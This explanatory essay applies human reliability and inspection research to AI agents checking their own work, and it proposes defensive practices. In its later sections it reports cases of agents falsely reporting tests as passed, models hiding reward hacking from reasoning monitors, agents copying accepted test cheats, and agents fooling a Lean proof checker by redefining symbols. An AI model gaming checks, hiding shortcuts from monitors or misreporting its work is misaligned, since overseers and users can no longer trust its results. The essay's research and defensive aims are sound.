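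This limits what a better checker can achieve. If training reduces k from 10% to 1%, an independent checker lets through a tenth as many errors. At high dependence (a = 1/2), the same training reduces the share of faulty jobs that escape only from 5.5% to 5.05%. Halving a to 1/4 and leaving k at 10% would reduce that share to 3.25%.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a man who checks his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures again from top to bottom, as he did the first time, they assume high dependence. If he adds from the bottom up, they assume low dependence, though not zero, because he may again misread a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and redoes the arithmetic without looking at his earlier work, they assume zero dependence. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, he will probably interpret it the same way the next day, so dependence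 for that kind of error is still high or complete.

Having a language model check its work in a fresh session is like a person waiting a day before checking their own. Both help more with slips than with an ambiguous request. Handing the work to somebody else doesn't always help either. If a taxpayer gives a tax firm a believable but wrong list of expenses, the firm can't detect the mistake, because its calculation depends entirely on that list.

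### Where the levels came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the numbers 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 by judgment, not measurement, and called them interim values. They had tried a logarithmic scale, but it produced joint error rates too low to believe. They had also tried placing the levels a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way from zero to complete dependence, but that made the jump from zero to low much too large. They advised analysts to use real data instead of the model whenever they had it.

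Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades. The two researchers set out to estimate a from experiments. Let w be the number of trials in which the first action failed, and m the number in which both failed. The observed chance that the second action fails, given that the first did, is m/w. Setting this equal to a + (1 − a)k and solving for a gives

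a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

Yang and Park applied this to students who had to raise the reactor's power from 2% to 50% in a simulated nuclear plant. In one pair of actions, five of 15 students failed the first, and one of those five also failed the second. They took k to be 0.001, so a is (1 − 0.005)/(5 × 0.999), or about 20%. Across the eight pairs they list, estimates of a ranged from 20% to 100%.

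These estimates are very imprecise because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. With one failure in five, the 95% confidence interval for the second failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, a range from practically no dependence to more than THERP's high level.

The value of k is also doubtful. Yang and Park could not measure it, because earlier actions might have affected every action in the experiment, so they used a standard figure for the error rate of a single action. But the students failed the first action in these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. If such students would fail the second action 10% of the time even without dependence, the same pair gives an a of only 11%. A weak student may also fail both actions without the first failure causing the second.

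Yang and Park present their work as preliminary, and it is better evidence that dependence can be estimated than of how large it is. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) still calls dependence between human actions a critical source of uncertainty in the field.

### Estimating dependence from a model's logs

A developer can apply the same formula to an agent, with far more trials. She needs a log of answers that someone has marked against a reference, with the checker's verdict on each. Here w is the number of wrong answers and m is the number of those the checker passed.

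She also needs k, the rate at which the checker misses errors unrelated to its own. She can approximate k by having the checker review another model's wrong answers to the same kind of question. Suppose models A and B each produce 200 wrong answers, and each model checks both sets.

| | Passed by model A | Passed by model B |
|---|---|---|
| A's 200 wrong answers | 120 (60%) | 50 (25%) |
| B's 200 wrong answers | 40 (20%) | 110 (55%) |

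For model A checking its own work, m is 120, w is 200 and k is 0.20. The formula gives (120 − 40)/(200 × 0.80), or 50%, which is THERP's high level. With this many answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 41% to 59%.

The developer needs both columns because A's errors might be harder to spot than B's, in which case B would also miss more of A's errors than of its own. In this example B misses fewer, so the problem is that each model is checking its own work.

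The estimate is still rough. If A and B share some blind spots, A's 20% miss rate on B's work already includes some dependence, and the true value of a is higher than 50%. Planted errors avoid this problem, but they may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate of a too high. The estimate can also be negative if the checker is stricter with its own work than with others'. Yang and Park set negative values to zero, but a developer who averages over many kinds of task should keep them, since otherwise chance alone will make the average positive.

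Like Juran's formula, this one ignores false alarms, so the developer has to report them separately.

### What a second inspector adds

In THERP, Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming that a self-check recovers few errors, if any. They estimate that a second person checking routine work misses 10% of errors with a checklist and 20% without written materials. If the check involves taking a measurement, the estimate falls to 1%. They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated these figures from factory studies and their own experience in weapons production.

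They attribute routine misses to trust. A checker who thinks the operator is reliable expects the work to be right and can overlook an obvious error. They put the miss rate at 5% when the operator is a novice, whose work the checker may examine more carefully.

They also describe an assembly plant where a check had become worthless. An inspector was supposed to look up the required torque in his own procedures, then watch the meter while the assembler tightened a part. In practice, the assembler called, "Hey, Joe, I need an over-the-shoulder," and Joe, the inspector, got the required torque from him instead of looking it up. While tightening the part, the assembler watched Joe instead of the meter and stopped when Joe said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that Joe caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

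In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming warned that adding a second inspector could make things worse, because each inspector relies on the other and nobody is responsible. Swain and Guttmann considered a similar worry, that an operator who knows someone will check her work becomes careless. They replied that checking would do harm overall only if it raised her error rate by more than the checker reduced it, and that they knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied.

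Both views are reasonable, and which one applies depends on how many errors the checker misses. Suppose the maker normally gets 10% of jobs wrong. If an independent checker misses 10% of errors, the pair does no worse than the maker normally does alone, even if the maker becomes careless enough to get every job wrong. If the checker is highly dependent on the maker and misses 55% of errors, the maker's error rate would have to rise above 18% to cancel the benefit. But if the checker only signs a form, the result gets worse as soon as the maker becomes less careful. A developer who stops reading an agent's code because a second agent has approved it runs the same risk if the second agent approves nearly everything.

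Adding inspectors brings diminishing returns. In an experiment at an electronics plant that Swain and Guttmann cite, the first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about 15% more, for a total of about 75%. Three independent inspections with a 45% detection rate would have found 83%. After the sixth, further inspection found practically nothing. The participants knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so later inspectors in ordinary work would probably do worse. For routine tasks, THERP therefore gives no credit for any checker after the second.

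Drug manufacturers also inspect repeatedly. Torbeck (2010), in *Statistical Solutions*, describes a line where inspectors examined each vial three times and rejected more vials in the second round than in the first. If inspectors always found the same share of the remaining defects, they would be expected to reject fewer vials in the second round, because the first leaves fewer defects to find. Unless the result was due to chance, the inspectors in the second round must have been looking harder or rejecting more readily.

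Inspectors can also spread false alarms to each other. At another company, rejections for spots on the vials' stoppers rose from at most 5% to more than 20% within weeks. One inspector had mentioned seeing more spots than usual, and the others began looking for them and eventually rejected stoppers for specks their managers couldn't see. The company had never defined how large a spot had to be to count as a defect. After it gave each inspector a reference card showing a minimum size, rejections fell to between 2% and 5% within one shift. False alarms could spread in the same way among models that review an answer and read each other's comments, so collecting their verdicts separately is safer.

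### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, distinguishes independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "this is five millilitres, isn't it?" and the second confirms it. Both nurses sign the chart in either case, so the signatures don't show which kind of check was done.

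In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines in an Australian children's hospital and distinguished independent double checks from primed ones. The nurses nearly always double-checked where the rules required it, but very rarely did so independently. Primed checks were not associated with fewer errors than a check by a single nurse. Independent checks were too rare for the study to show how well they work.

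*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Most studies in that review did not define an independent check or record whether nurses did one. The intensive-care study itself found that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, but the prescriptions that staff chose to double-check may have differed from the others.

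Staff may skip most of a check even when it is required. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to spot errors and give an opioid safely, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item they completed most often. Staff may also disagree about what they are signing for. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, which compared 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where the second signature was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. The nurses in its focus group thought the signature confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe.

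The usual reflection loop is a primed check, since the model receives the question and a finished answer to review. To make the check independent, a program can have a second model answer the question without seeing the first answer, then compare the two. This works for questions with short answers. When the answer is a large program, the second model can write tests from the specification before it sees the code.

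### What breaks dependence

A check by a different person isn't necessarily independent. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a guide to a simpler successor to THERP, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that separate failures are linked when the people involved keep a wrong understanding of the situation. A new crew or a long delay may change that understanding, but both crews may share the same workplace assumptions. New information is the most reliable remedy, provided it is strong enough that people reconsider instead of explaining it away.

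One of Whaley and Kelly's cases is a shut-down reactor that was losing cooling water through a stuck valve. The operators noticed and closed off the leak within 17 minutes. For the safety analysis, regulators had to consider whether operators who missed the leak, perhaps because they didn't believe the gauge showing the water level falling, would also fail to pump in more water. Whaley and Kelly assume zero dependence between the two failures, even for the same crew, because the pumps would start to malfunction and set off alarms that nobody could mistake for a faulty gauge.

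Who should do the check also depends on the kind of error. An operator who has misdiagnosed a fault is probably more likely to make another error, while one who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is not. An agent that mistypes a file name can therefore reasonably check its own work, because its plan was correct and it can compare the name with that plan. If it has misunderstood which file the user wanted, it needs evidence from outside its own reasoning to find the mistake, such as an error message or the user's reply.

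### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A language model can be shown exactly the same mistake as its own work or as someone else's, which would be hard to do with people. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this with 14 openly available models that were not trained for long reasoning. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the same wrong answer appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there.

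Tsui used very easy questions, grade-school mathematics with an error planted in the solution, and harder mathematics with errors that other models had really made. He calls the difference between the conditions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer after their own error than after a user's. For example, a model with this average drop that reached the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error would do so only about 21% of the time after its own. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they did not correct.

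When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 92% of the planted errors in grade-school mathematics when they were presented as its own and 89% when they were presented as the user's. Tsui attributes the difference between reasoning models and other models to training data. The typical example in the ordinary training sets he examined contained no words like "wait" or "however", while the typical example contained 30 in one large set of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Training a small Llama model on only 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

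There are two reasons not to apply the 64.5% figure to a reflection loop. First, the conditions differed both in whose error it was and in whether the model began a new reply or continued partway through an answer, and Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate these two effects. Second, a loop that sends a draft back with a request for criticism also starts a new reply, so it may already avoid much of the problem.

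Planted errors also differ from the errors a model makes itself. A researcher can insert "1 + 1 is 3" into a model's answer even though the model would have written 2. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and might have caught some of those on a second attempt even without the change of apparent author. For the great majority of real errors, the change made no difference, either because the model lacked the knowledge to correct them or because it repeated the mistake.

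### Changing only the label

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the label more directly. Chat programs label each piece of text a model receives with its source, such as the user, a tool or the system's stored memory. The researchers planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, either as it stood or with an exact copy of the claim added under another label. They used only problems on which the model had not corrected the claim when no one asked for an audit.

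The table shows how often four of the models explicitly said that the claim was wrong, on about 30 arithmetic problems each.

| | No copy | Copy from the user | Copy from a tool | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one label raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim in the model's own reasoning hardly helped, so the effect didn't come only from pointing to the right line. It didn't come only from the label either, since for Qwen, putting the copy in meaningless tags raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and labelling the copy as memory raised it further, to 70%.

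Chen and colleagues conclude that models fail to self-correct largely because of labelling, not because they lack the ability. That is fair if self-correction means naming the mistake, but the models' final answers hardly improved. Often a model had worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong one. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, although with 30 problems the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. The researchers also knew which claim was wrong because they had planted it. A developer without that knowledge would have to relabel every step or find the wrong one first.

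Another of their experiments used problems that Qwen had solved correctly. A wrong claim in Qwen's own reasoning ended up in its final answer 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came only from a user, a tool or memory. This suggests hiding all the earlier reasoning from the checker and presenting the draft as a document to review. But when the researchers told Qwen to treat the memory as true without verifying it, Qwen adopted the wrong claim 70% of the time. A prompt that introduces a draft as "the verified result from the previous step" might have the same effect.

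### Judges that prefer their own answers

A fresh session removes the label and the earlier reasoning, but the model may still recognise its own style, or favour it without recognising it. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries above those of other models and of people, even though human readers judged them about equally good. The models also recognised their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own work also grew.

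A model that prefers its own answers may be judging accurately, because if it is right more often than another model, any accurate judge will choose its answers more often. The preference does harm only when it makes the judge choose a worse answer, and measuring that requires questions with known answers or ratings by people. Those models are also old. A developer can test a current model by having it judge pairs of answers in which its own answer is the wrong one, then comparing its mistakes with another model's on the same pairs.

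### Different models with the same mistakes

Using a different company's model as the checker removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but different models often make the same errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one public set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for those models' accuracy.

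The THERP handbook expects something like this of people, and advises assuming more dependence between colleagues with similar training and responsibilities. Language models also have similar training, because they learn from much of the same text and developers often train one model on another's output.

A second model can still catch many errors. Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and model B answers the same questions independently and rejects any answer that differs from its own. If B also gets 40 of those 100 questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as A on 24 of the 40 (60%), it passes those 24 errors and rejects the other 76, including 16 where B's own answer is wrong but different from A's.

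A weaker checker may therefore catch more errors than a stronger one if it shares fewer of the maker's blind spots. A checker that shares the maker's blind spots on 50% of errors (a) and misses 10% of the rest (k) misses 55% overall. With a at 5% and k at 30%, a checker misses only 33.5%. The weaker model will probably raise more false alarms, though, and the maker shouldn't automatically adopt its corrections, since Llama 3.2 lost many right answers after reading Mistral's solutions.

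### Comparing the choices

Where a sound verifier exists, a developer should use it, and the choice of checker matters much less. Otherwise she has roughly four options.

| Checker | What it shares with the maker | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | Its reasoning, its reading of the task and its training | Little, unless a tool or the user supplies new information |
| Same model, fresh session | Its training, and probably its reading of an ambiguous request | A look at the work without the reasoning behind it |
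| Another model | Much of its training data, and any fault in the request or files | Different mistakes on some questions |
| A person | Any fault in the request or files, and the agent's conclusion if she reads it first | Knowledge of what the user wants and access to other records |

Checking in the same session uses the least compute and is adequate for slips that a test or an error message would reveal. A fresh session uses more, because the model has to read the work again, but it is an easy improvement. The experiment with Qwen and the film-rating study both support using one. The new session should receive the original request but not the maker's summary of why the work is correct. A checker given only the maker's version of the request can't detect that the maker misread it.

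Another model is worth its cost when the swap test on the developer's own tasks shows that it catches errors the first model misses. None of the studies of models described here compares all four options on the same errors, so general advice about which is best would be mostly guesswork.

A person is the most expensive checker, and her check can depend on the agent's work as much as any other. If she reads the agent's report and then looks for confirmation, her check is primed. To check the charity's expense summary independently, she could add up one office's payments from the original file before opening the agent's document. Reading the criteria is also a good use of her time.

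A person checking the answers could save time by reading only those on which two models disagree. In the example with models A and B, suppose B also rejects 45 of A's 900 right answers. The person then reads 121 answers instead of 1,000 and can fix the 76 errors among them. She would miss the 24 errors on which both models agree, which are among the other 879 answers, so she should also check a random sample of those. A sample of 100 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 24 errors.

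## Keeping the check from hiding errors

A person who samples the answers that two models agree on will find the models' shared errors only if she reads those answers as carefully as any others. But the answers are already marked as checked, which gives her a reason to skim.

### How a self-check can let more errors through

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Its self-check misses 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. It passes 80 wrong answers and 855 right ones, so about 8.6% of the passed answers are wrong, compared with 10% before the check.

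A person reviews the work next. Without the self-check, she would catch 60% of the wrong answers and miss the other 40, which is 4.0% of all answers. Suppose the agent repairs all 20 of the errors its check found and spoils none of the right answers it rejected. Every answer then reaches the reviewer marked "verified", so she reads faster and catches only 30% of the errors. She misses 56 of the remaining 80, or 5.6% of all answers.

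If she had kept catching 60%, only 32 errors would have escaped, so the label did the damage. She has to catch at least half of the remaining errors for the self-check to do no harm. In general, if the self-check misses a share m of errors and the reviewer used to catch a share r, her new catch rate must stay above

1 − (1 − r)/m

If the self-check missed only 40% of errors, this would be zero, so she could stop reading altogether and no more errors would escape than before.

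The fall from 60% to 30% is an assumption, and a developer would have to measure the actual fall, for instance by planting known faults in both labelled and unlabelled work. A fall is plausible, since Swain and Guttmann's handbook for nuclear plants assumes that a checker misses twice as many errors when she trusts the operator as when the operator is a novice. A label that says what the check covered, such as "the program ran without crashing on three inputs", would give the reviewer less reason to relax than "verified".

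### Readings just inside the limit

In that example the self-check was weak, but its results were recorded truthfully. Juran described inspectors who see a reading slightly over the limit and write down one that passes, which he called flinching. The inspector may think a hundredth of a millimetre can't matter, or may want to avoid an argument with the machinist.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 shafts with a maximum allowed diameter of 20.10 mm. The diameters are normally distributed with a mean of 20.00 mm and a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. The inspector records every 20.11 mm shaft as 20.10 mm, and does the same with three of the five that measure 20.12 mm.

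| Diameter in mm | 20.08 | 20.09 | 20.10 | 20.11 | 20.12 | 20.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 22 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Recorded number | 22 | 16 | 21 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The recorded counts jump at the 20.10 mm limit and then drop to zero, although nothing about the machine changes there. Anyone with the individual readings can see this without remeasuring any shafts. A summary would hide it because it would give only the number of failures, which the inspector has reduced from 18 to 8.

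The pile-up may have a cause other than flinching, such as machinists reworking the shafts that were just over the limit, or a gauge that sticks. Deming (1972), in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions*, warns that statistics can only draw attention to an inspector who is out of line, and that discarding his work requires an engineering reason. Measuring some of the 20.10 mm shafts again would settle the matter.

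A developer can look for the same pattern in a reflection loop that has a pass mark. If the agent scores its own work from 0 to 1 and has to redo anything below 0.6, she can plot the scores and look for a pile-up just above 0.6. Models may give round scores more often anyway, so she should also move the pass mark to 0.7 and see whether the pile-up moves with it.

Records that vary too little can also be a sign of faked checks. Quality Magazine describes an operator who kept some good parts and measured those whenever the sampling plan called for a measurement. He was caught because the readings from his shift varied too little. Deming advised supervisors to plot each inspector's results hour by hour and watch for anyone who was always high, always low or "too uniform".

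### False and missing inspection records

Juran separated conscious errors, such as flinching, from errors caused by inattention or lack of skill. He recognised that a conscious error may begin with a manager who wants the goods shipped. Training and better gauges will reduce unintentional errors, but they won't help an inspector who knows the right reading but is afraid to record it.

Daihatsu, a carmaker owned by Toyota, had this problem on a large scale. In December 2023, an independent committee reported 174 irregularities in the tests that Daihatsu's models had to pass before going on sale. Staff had put false statements in the documents in 143 cases, improperly modified or adjusted something for the test in 28, and manipulated the original data in three. In some crash tests, for example, a timer rather than the car's sensor set off the airbag, so the test couldn't show whether the sensor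 would have detected the crash. In January 2024, Japan's transport ministry revoked its approval of three models.

These were deliberate acts, but the committee blamed management first. Development schedules were so tight that staff felt they had to pass every test at the first attempt. Dismissing the people who filled in the forms would have left their successors under the same pressure.

A missing record can hide a fault even if nobody lies. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that factory workers had opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have led to an inspection after the panel was closed. Nobody made that record, so the inspection was never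 listed, and a report that all listed inspections were complete could still have been true.

Later that year, the US Federal Aviation Administration began investigating whether Boeing staff had completed inspections on another aircraft, the 787, and whether they had falsified records. The inspections covered the electrical bonding where the wings join the body. The head of the 787 programme had told employees that several people had recorded a required test as complete without performing it. Boeing learned of this because a worker noticed and reported it.

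### Fear and targets

Deming thought fear caused much false reporting. "Fear invites wrong figures," he wrote in *The New Economics*, because someone who wants to keep his job may bring his boss only good news.

*Out of the Crisis* describes a factory where the share of defective items stayed just below 10% every day for two months. The average was a little under 9%, so with a daily sample of about 200 items, chance alone should have pushed the figure above 10% on about one day in four. The inspector was protecting her colleagues' jobs, because a rumour had gone round that the manager would close the plant if the figure ever reached 10%.

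A target can make a figure unreliable even without such a threat, because there is often an easier way to meet the target than improving the work. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, mentions a company that reduced its defect count by removing eight of its ten inspectors. If the other two kept the same pace, they would find about a fifth as many defects in the same goods, and customers would later return the rest with claims. Deming also estimated from experience that about 85% of faults came from the system, which only management could change. A worker therefore has few honest ways to meet a "zero defects" target.

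Baudin (2012) objects that fear doesn't always impair performance, and points out that managers such as Jack Welch at General Electric saw nothing wrong with making employees fear for their jobs. Baudin may be right about output, but an inspection record's only purpose is to be accurate, and a frightened inspector can make it look better by not reporting defects.

Models can also learn to pursue a number even when that harms the work. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that could see a score or balance as they worked. The agents kept trying to raise the displayed number in areas they had not trained on, and sacrificed the real task to do it. These agents had learned the behavior during training, so the result doesn't show that every agent will do the same when a developer shows it a pass rate.

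### Agents that report checks they did not run

An agent that reports that all tests pass may have seen them fail or never run them. OpenAI published figures on this kind of misreporting when it released GPT-5 in 2025. It gave models coding tasks that were partly impossible, for instance because a tool was missing. An earlier model, o3, misrepresented what it had done in 47.4% of cases, and GPT-5 with reasoning did so in 16.5%. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI classed 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive.

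These figures cover more than false test reports, and neither model is current. But both misreported far more often on the impossible tasks, where reporting honestly would have meant admitting failure.

A developer can catch such a report by comparing it with a log that the surrounding program keeps, without having to decide whether the model was "lying". If the log contains no test run, or only a failed one, the report is false. If the log contains a pass and the code is still wrong, the report was accurate but the test was too weak, as in many of the failures in the BOBA benchmark. To test whether pressure contributed to a false report, she can change what the instructions reward and see whether such reports become rarer.

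### What happens when a penalty depends on detection

The obvious response to false reports is to penalise them during training. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses why this can backfire. Suppose breaking a rule earns the model an extra reward G, and a monitor detects the violation with probability d and imposes a penalty P. Breaking the rule then raises the expected reward whenever

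G > dP

If G is 10 points, d is 20% and P is 30 points, the average penalty is only 6 points, so training favours the violation. A penalty above 50 points would reverse this, but it would also increase the reward for avoiding detection. If the model learned to halve d, the penalty would have to exceed 100 points. Baum concludes that further training can make a model less safe, and that a better monitor helps but does not remove the problem.

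A model can avoid detection most easily when the monitor relies on what the model admits. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model, where a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score) had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

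Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. The number that the model did not mention would rise from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80.

This is a single run, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks about equally often throughout, so the penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the first run as an example of why.

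Leaving the reasoning unpenalized may not be enough to prevent concealment. In 2026, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that models learned to conceal reward hacking even when training penalized only their final actions, and that the concealment carried over to new tasks.

### Cheating that spreads after a check accepts it

A weak check can also mislead other agents, which may take a pass as a sign of what is allowed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The honest options were to submit correct code anyway or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and Vaid counts doing so as cheating.

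Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with any code that passed the tests marked as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat, as this table of cheating rates for three OpenAI models shows.

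| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given this sentence and an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. The sentence was true and didn't permit cheating, but agents could learn from it what the check would accept.

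Rejecting the cheats afterwards helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) cheated as well. Vaid's conclusion that rejection offers little protection seems too pessimistic. The 34% rate is far below 94%, although the figures come from different experiments, but it is still much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. One likely reason, which Vaid also suggests, is that agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. It would therefore be safer to remove the code from the shared record than to leave it there labelled "rejected".

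An honest agent's warning that named the faulty test worked better, unless the record already showed the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Starting a fresh session also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

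The results differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Claude Code on the project 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack. Mawer takes this to mean that the danger lies in the rules for accepting work, not in the existing code. The choice of model could explain the result equally well, since Vaid's Claude agents didn't copy cheats even when the rules had accepted them. Claude isn't always the more careful model, however. In a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

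Vaid planted most of the first cheats, and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary projects. But cheats have also spread after an agent discovered them itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean. One found that the grader allowed it to redefine the symbols in a theorem. This was like proving that 1 + 1 = 3 after defining "3" as 2. The theorem's text stayed the same, so the checker accepted the proof.

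The platform then stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fake ones. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating. This is error laundering by a proof checker, the kind of check people have most reason to trust. The checker verified the proofs, but the statements they proved no longer meant what they appeared to mean. For the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools guarded against this by comparing the final theorem with the statement in Lean's shared library.

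### Longer logs with almost the same output

A long record of checking can give false reassurance even when it is accurate. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (Zhang, Chen and Feng, July 2026) compared three ways of finding the datasets mentioned in up to 50 machine-learning papers. The first was a fixed sequence of steps without reflection. In the second, an agent scored each result by simple rules and retried the poor ones. The third added criticism written by a language model. All three used the same small model, with 7 billion parameters.

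| | Fixed steps | Rule-based reflection | Reflection by a model as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset records | 158 | 165 | 168 |
| Records with a link to the dataset | 30 | 27 | 31 |
| Lines in the log | 7,084 | 50,189 for both together | 50,189 for both together |

Even if the two agents each wrote half of their shared log, each agent logged about three and a half times as many lines as the fixed steps did, for 4% to 6% more records. The log contains 2,222 mentions of retries and 1,967 of reflection.

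The extra records may not all be improvements. The agent with both kinds of reflection found 30 records that the fixed steps did not, but did not find 20 that the fixed steps did. Nobody checked the records against a complete, correct list, so some of the 30 could be wrong and some of the missing 20 could be right. Zhang and colleagues also ran each method only once, so the small differences could be due to chance.

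One of Zhang and colleagues' cases shows how a check can create work. The agent found no datasets in a theoretical paper about how many samples a learning algorithm needs. It gave itself a quality score of 0.10, searched twice more and then gave up. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure and the log as useful for revealing it, but the paper may have had no datasets to find.

The log did help to diagnose problems. In another case, the model generated a criticism that the agent had read mainly the abstract and introduction, with a recommendation to look in the experiments section. A developer can use that to improve the system, but for a user, thousands of lines about reflection and retries are not evidence that the answer is right.

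### Keeping the record honest

A verdict is easier to fake than the evidence for it, so the record should contain both. Deming wrote in 1972 that an average and standard deviation can't normally replace the measurements, and that the conditions of a test matter as much as its result. For a coding agent, this means storing the command, its full output, and an identifier for the exact version of the code it tested. The program around the agent should write this record where the agent can't edit it. The program should also hold the list of required checks, so that a check nobody ran appears as a gap, which the missing inspection of the 737's panel did not.

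Somebody outside the loop should then audit a random sample, including work with a clean report. In the first example of this section, 80 of the 935 answers that passed the self-check were wrong. An auditor who correctly judged 50 of the 935, picked at random, would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. She should choose the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't treat those answers differently.

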